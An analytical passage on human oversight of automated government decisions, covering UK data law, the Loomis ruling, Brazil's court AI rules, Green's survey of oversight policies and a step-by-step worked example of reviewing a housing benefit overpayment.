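A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, the automated assessment of somebody's personal characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what does or doesn't count. A government could therefore declare that a brief check by an official is meaningful, and the safeguards would no longer apply to decisions checked that way.

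The intelligence services have a looser test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never opened the file.

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on public services from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, points out that under UK law, human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and that organisations may also have to provide it afterwards. This gives organisations a reason to describe their routine checks as meaningful, because doing so can spare them the duties that follow a solely automated decision.

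The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, found signs of this in recruitment. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who used automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions", according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* adds that many employers had said their tools only supported human decisions. Thirty employers is a small sample, but the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

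The regulator's consultation on more detailed guidance (ICO, 2026) closed on 29 May. In *Automated decision-making* (2026), Burges Salmon expected a statutory code of practice to follow later in the year.

In September 2026, California banned dismissals decided by AI alone. The ban has much the same weakness as one on "solely" automated decisions, because an employer may be able to comply by having a manager approve every dismissal. How much the ban protects workers will depend on what the manager has to examine.

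### Rules for judges in Wisconsin and Brazil

In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided whether a judge could consider a COMPAS score when sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and COMPAS rated him high-risk. He argued that he could not challenge a secret formula and that a score based on groups of offenders was not an individual assessment.

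In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's appeal against the use of a COMPAS risk score in his sentencing. It ruled that judges could consider the score but could not use it to decide whether an offender went to prison or for how long. Reports containing a score also had to include a written warning about the tool's limits, including concerns about its treatment of minority offenders. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have chosen the same one without the score.

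Green considers this contradictory. Scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so if they can't change any, there is no reason to show them to judges. The court did allow scores to inform other matters, such as the conditions of an offender's supervision, so the contradiction isn't quite complete. But judges may not know whether a score has affected a sentence. Green cites evidence that seeing algorithmic advice changes how people make decisions without their realising it, and a written warning does little to prevent this.

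Brazil restricted such tools more tightly. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) reports that the debate over *Loomis* helped inspire the country's 2020 rules on AI in courts. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees most of the country's courts, set out the current rules in *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025*. They prohibit systems whose results people can't review or change. They also prohibit assessing people's personality or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending when the prediction would be grounds for a ruling.

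Judges may use language models for support, but must check the output and remain fully responsible for the decision. If a model helps to write a ruling, the court's internal system must record this automatically, but the judge does not have to mention it in the ruling. Auditors can therefore trace the use of AI, but the losing party may not know that a model was used and so may not know to question it.

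Workload makes these checks harder. Ferrari and colleagues, one of whom is a federal judge who helped draft the resolution, report that a Brazilian judge issues about 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves under an hour for each, before any time spent on hearings or procedural orders. A model that drafts rulings could give judges more time to read carefully, or courts could expect more rulings from them.

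Besides review by individual judges, the resolution requires regular audits of high-risk systems and an assessment of their effects on fundamental rights. Courts must stop using any system whose discriminatory bias they can't remove. A national committee supervises the rules, and its members from the legal profession and civil society can speak but not vote. The rules also require training for judges, but training doesn't show whether a judge can find a mistake in a well-written draft.

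### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were policy guidance, and ten were about American risk assessment tools. He sorted them by their main requirement or recommendation.

| Main demand | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
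| Limits on solely automated decisions | 20 | Agencies can avoid the limits with a token human check |
| Human discretion | 14 | People often reject good advice and accept bad advice |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients help little |

The usual requirements for meaningful human input are that people have the authority to disagree with the tool, understand it, and pay attention to all the relevant information. Most judges already have that authority, but the experiments on reviewers found that explanations can increase trust without improving accuracy, and that risk scores can distract people from other considerations.

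Green also argues that these policies give false assurance. People who believe that an official will catch errors may accept a tool they would otherwise reject. An agency can then praise the tool's accuracy but answer critics by saying that a person makes the final decision. Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm as objective and precise, but described it as just a "second opinion".

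He also cites the case of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor detective work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives could have investigated more carefully, but that would not have made the system accurate, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Elish described the same shift of blame at Three Mile Island.

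Green's evidence that reviewers often fail is strong, but he goes too far when he rejects human oversight as a safeguard. The child protection workers he mentions corrected many of the faulty scores they were given. In the later trial, children had fewer injuries when teams could see a score, which also suggests that people and algorithms can work well together. Green gives examples to support his charge that oversight provides false assurance, but he does not measure how many flawed tools governments adopted because of that assurance. The evidence does support his demand that agencies stop assuming oversight works.

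### Institutional oversight before a tool is used

Green proposes making institutional oversight the main safeguard. Before an agency uses an algorithm for serious decisions, it would have to justify the algorithm in a written report. The public or a democratically accountable body would then review the report, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

The agency would first ask whether to ban the use outright, as some American cities have banned police facial recognition. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, the agency could rely mainly on the algorithm. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In the remaining cases, people would decide alone unless research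 showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

The agency would also have to show that the proposed human role works. Green suggests testing the tool with lay people first, because these experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use it. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how officials use it, for instance by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group. None of the 41 policies required pre-launch tests of how people and the algorithm perform together.

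Forms of public approval already exist. Since 2018, departments in Cambridge, Massachusetts, have had to publish a report on any new surveillance technology and get the city council's approval. American federal agencies publish draft regulations and answer public comments, and Green would extend this procedure to algorithms.

Approval is a weak safeguard when the people giving it lack important information. Australia's Cabinet committee approved the Robodebt proposal without learning that it relied on averaged income. A public report describing the calculation would have given welfare lawyers a chance to object. An agency could still leave bad results out of such a report or choose an easy test, but independent testers would reduce that risk.

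Green's rule could also allow poor human decision-making to continue, because it requires evidence for a new algorithm but none for existing practice. If officials' unaided judgements are very noisy, delaying a useful tool also does harm. An agency could avoid this by measuring the error and noise of its current practice in the same trial as the algorithm and publishing the results for both.

### Contesting a decision

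Routine review of every case can add little accuracy, or even reduce it. But Kaminski and Urban, who argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, could reply that review provides more than accuracy. Someone who contests a decision can learn the reasons for it, answer them and get a response from an official with the power to change the result. The claimant has this chance to answer even when the official listens and then confirms a decision that was already correct.

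Review on request also differs from a routine check because the claimant can supply new information. The students in Zurich who adjusted a model's predictions had only the information the model used. A benefits claimant may have a payslip or a doctor's letter that the agency has never seen. So poor results from some routine reviews don't show that appeals will do equally badly.

Green objects that a right to human intervention makes people ask for help after they have been harmed, and that many lack the means or knowledge to ask. Those who do ask may wait a long time for a correction. These are good reasons not to rely on appeals alone. They are also reasons to make appeals easy and to suspend the decision until the appeal is resolved, which would be pointless if appeals had no value.

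However, this reply justifies giving a hearing to people who want one, but not requiring a signature from an official who has had no time to read the file.

### A benefits decision, step by step

Suppose that an agency combines these ideas to examine 20,000 possible overpayments of housing benefit a year. Tax records suggest that one claimant, an office cleaner called Leila, earned more than she reported, and the agency must decide whether she has to repay £900. Some steps in this arrangement are better supported by evidence than others.

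| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A minister sets the target and threshold | Strong that the target matters; who sets it is a question of accountability |
| The agency tests officers with the tool before using it | Field trials show that such tests are possible and informative |
| The officer forms a view before seeing the score | Mixed results in experiments |
| The officer records reasons for agreeing or overriding | Little direct evidence |
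| The agency inserts known errors | Experiments support it as a way to measure reviewers, not to improve them |
| Second officers review a sample of cases | Strong as a way to measure noise, not to reduce it |
| An independent body hears appeals | Mostly legal argument and individual cases |

The minister first chooses what the algorithm should predict. The target should be whether payslips show that a claimant received more than the law allowed. Past repayments would be a poor target, because frightened people sometimes pay money they don't owe. The minister also sets the threshold by deciding how much worse it is to pursue an innocent person than to miss a real debt. The minister then publishes both choices and defends them in parliament.

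Before the launch, auditors establish the right answer in a few thousand old cases. The agency randomly assigns officers to decide these cases with or without the score and compares both groups' accuracy with that of the algorithm alone. If officers using the score do worse than the algorithm, the agency can have them review only doubtful cases and use the saved time for appeals. The agency publishes the results, and a parliamentary committee decides whether it may go ahead.

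When Leila's case arrives, the officer reads the file and records a provisional answer before the computer shows the score and the main facts behind it. Green considers this order promising, and it helped in his experiments with Chen, but it gave little protection against a wrong rating in the Spanish study of criminal cases. The provisional answers also show how well officers decide on their own and whether their skill is fading.

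The officer then gives a reason for the final decision, whether or not it follows the score. If only overrides needed a reason, agreeing with the score would be easier. In Leila's case, the officer overrides the score because the tax record includes holiday pay from a job that ended before her claim. The agency later checks a sample of overrides against payslips and groups the results by the officer's reason. Suppose 85% of overrides based on a faulty record prove right, but only 40% of those based on an impression of honesty do. The agency should correct the records and stop officers from overriding on impressions alone. Green includes written reasons for overrides among the measures researchers still need to evaluate.

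To test its reviewers, the agency puts a wrong score into one file in fifty, and the system stops any resulting letter before it reaches a claimant. Officers know this happens but not in which files. An officer who reviews 1,000 files sees 20 planted errors. If the officer catches 12, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so the agency should not discipline anyone over such a result. If ten officers together catch 120 out of 200, the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The planted errors must resemble real ones, because reviewers who notice an absurd score may still miss a plausible one.

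The agency also measures how often officers replace correct results with wrong ones, and repeats the measurement whenever the algorithm improves. If officers start introducing more errors than they correct, the agency should no longer have them review every case.

For 1,000 of the 20,000 cases, chosen at random, a second officer decides independently without seeing the first officer's answer. Suppose that the two disagree in 120 cases, or 12%. If every case has a right answer, one officer must be wrong each time they disagree, so at least 120 of the 2,000 decisions, or 6%, are wrong. For yes-or-no decisions, this minimum equals the noise squared in the error equation:

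noise² = share of pairs that disagree ÷ 2

0.06 = 0.12 ÷ 2

Two officers may agree only because they both accepted the same bad score, so in half of the sampled cases neither officer should see the score. A third officer settles any disagreement before the agency writes to the claimant.

If the agency demands money from Leila, its letter lists the earnings it used and explains what evidence would change the result. She can appeal for free to a tribunal outside the agency, and repays nothing while she waits. LOTI asks that human review be timely, meaningful and competent. For this tribunal, that means a deadline, the power to cancel the debt, and members who understand benefit law. The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* guarantees less, because it requires human intervention "on the part of the controller" (the organisation responsible for the decision), which a colleague of the first officer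 could provide.

The tribunal reads the payslips and hears from Leila before it sees any score. If it finds an error in the agency's method, and not just in a fact about her, a named senior official must suspend the method until it is corrected and check every case it was used to decide. Without this duty, an agency could keep using the method despite losing repeated appeals, as happened with Robodebt.

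People who never appeal also need some protection. Each year the agency could have independent investigators re-examine 500 unchallenged demands. If 50 proved wrong, the agency could estimate that about one in ten unchallenged demands was mistaken, even if the tribunal received very few complaints.
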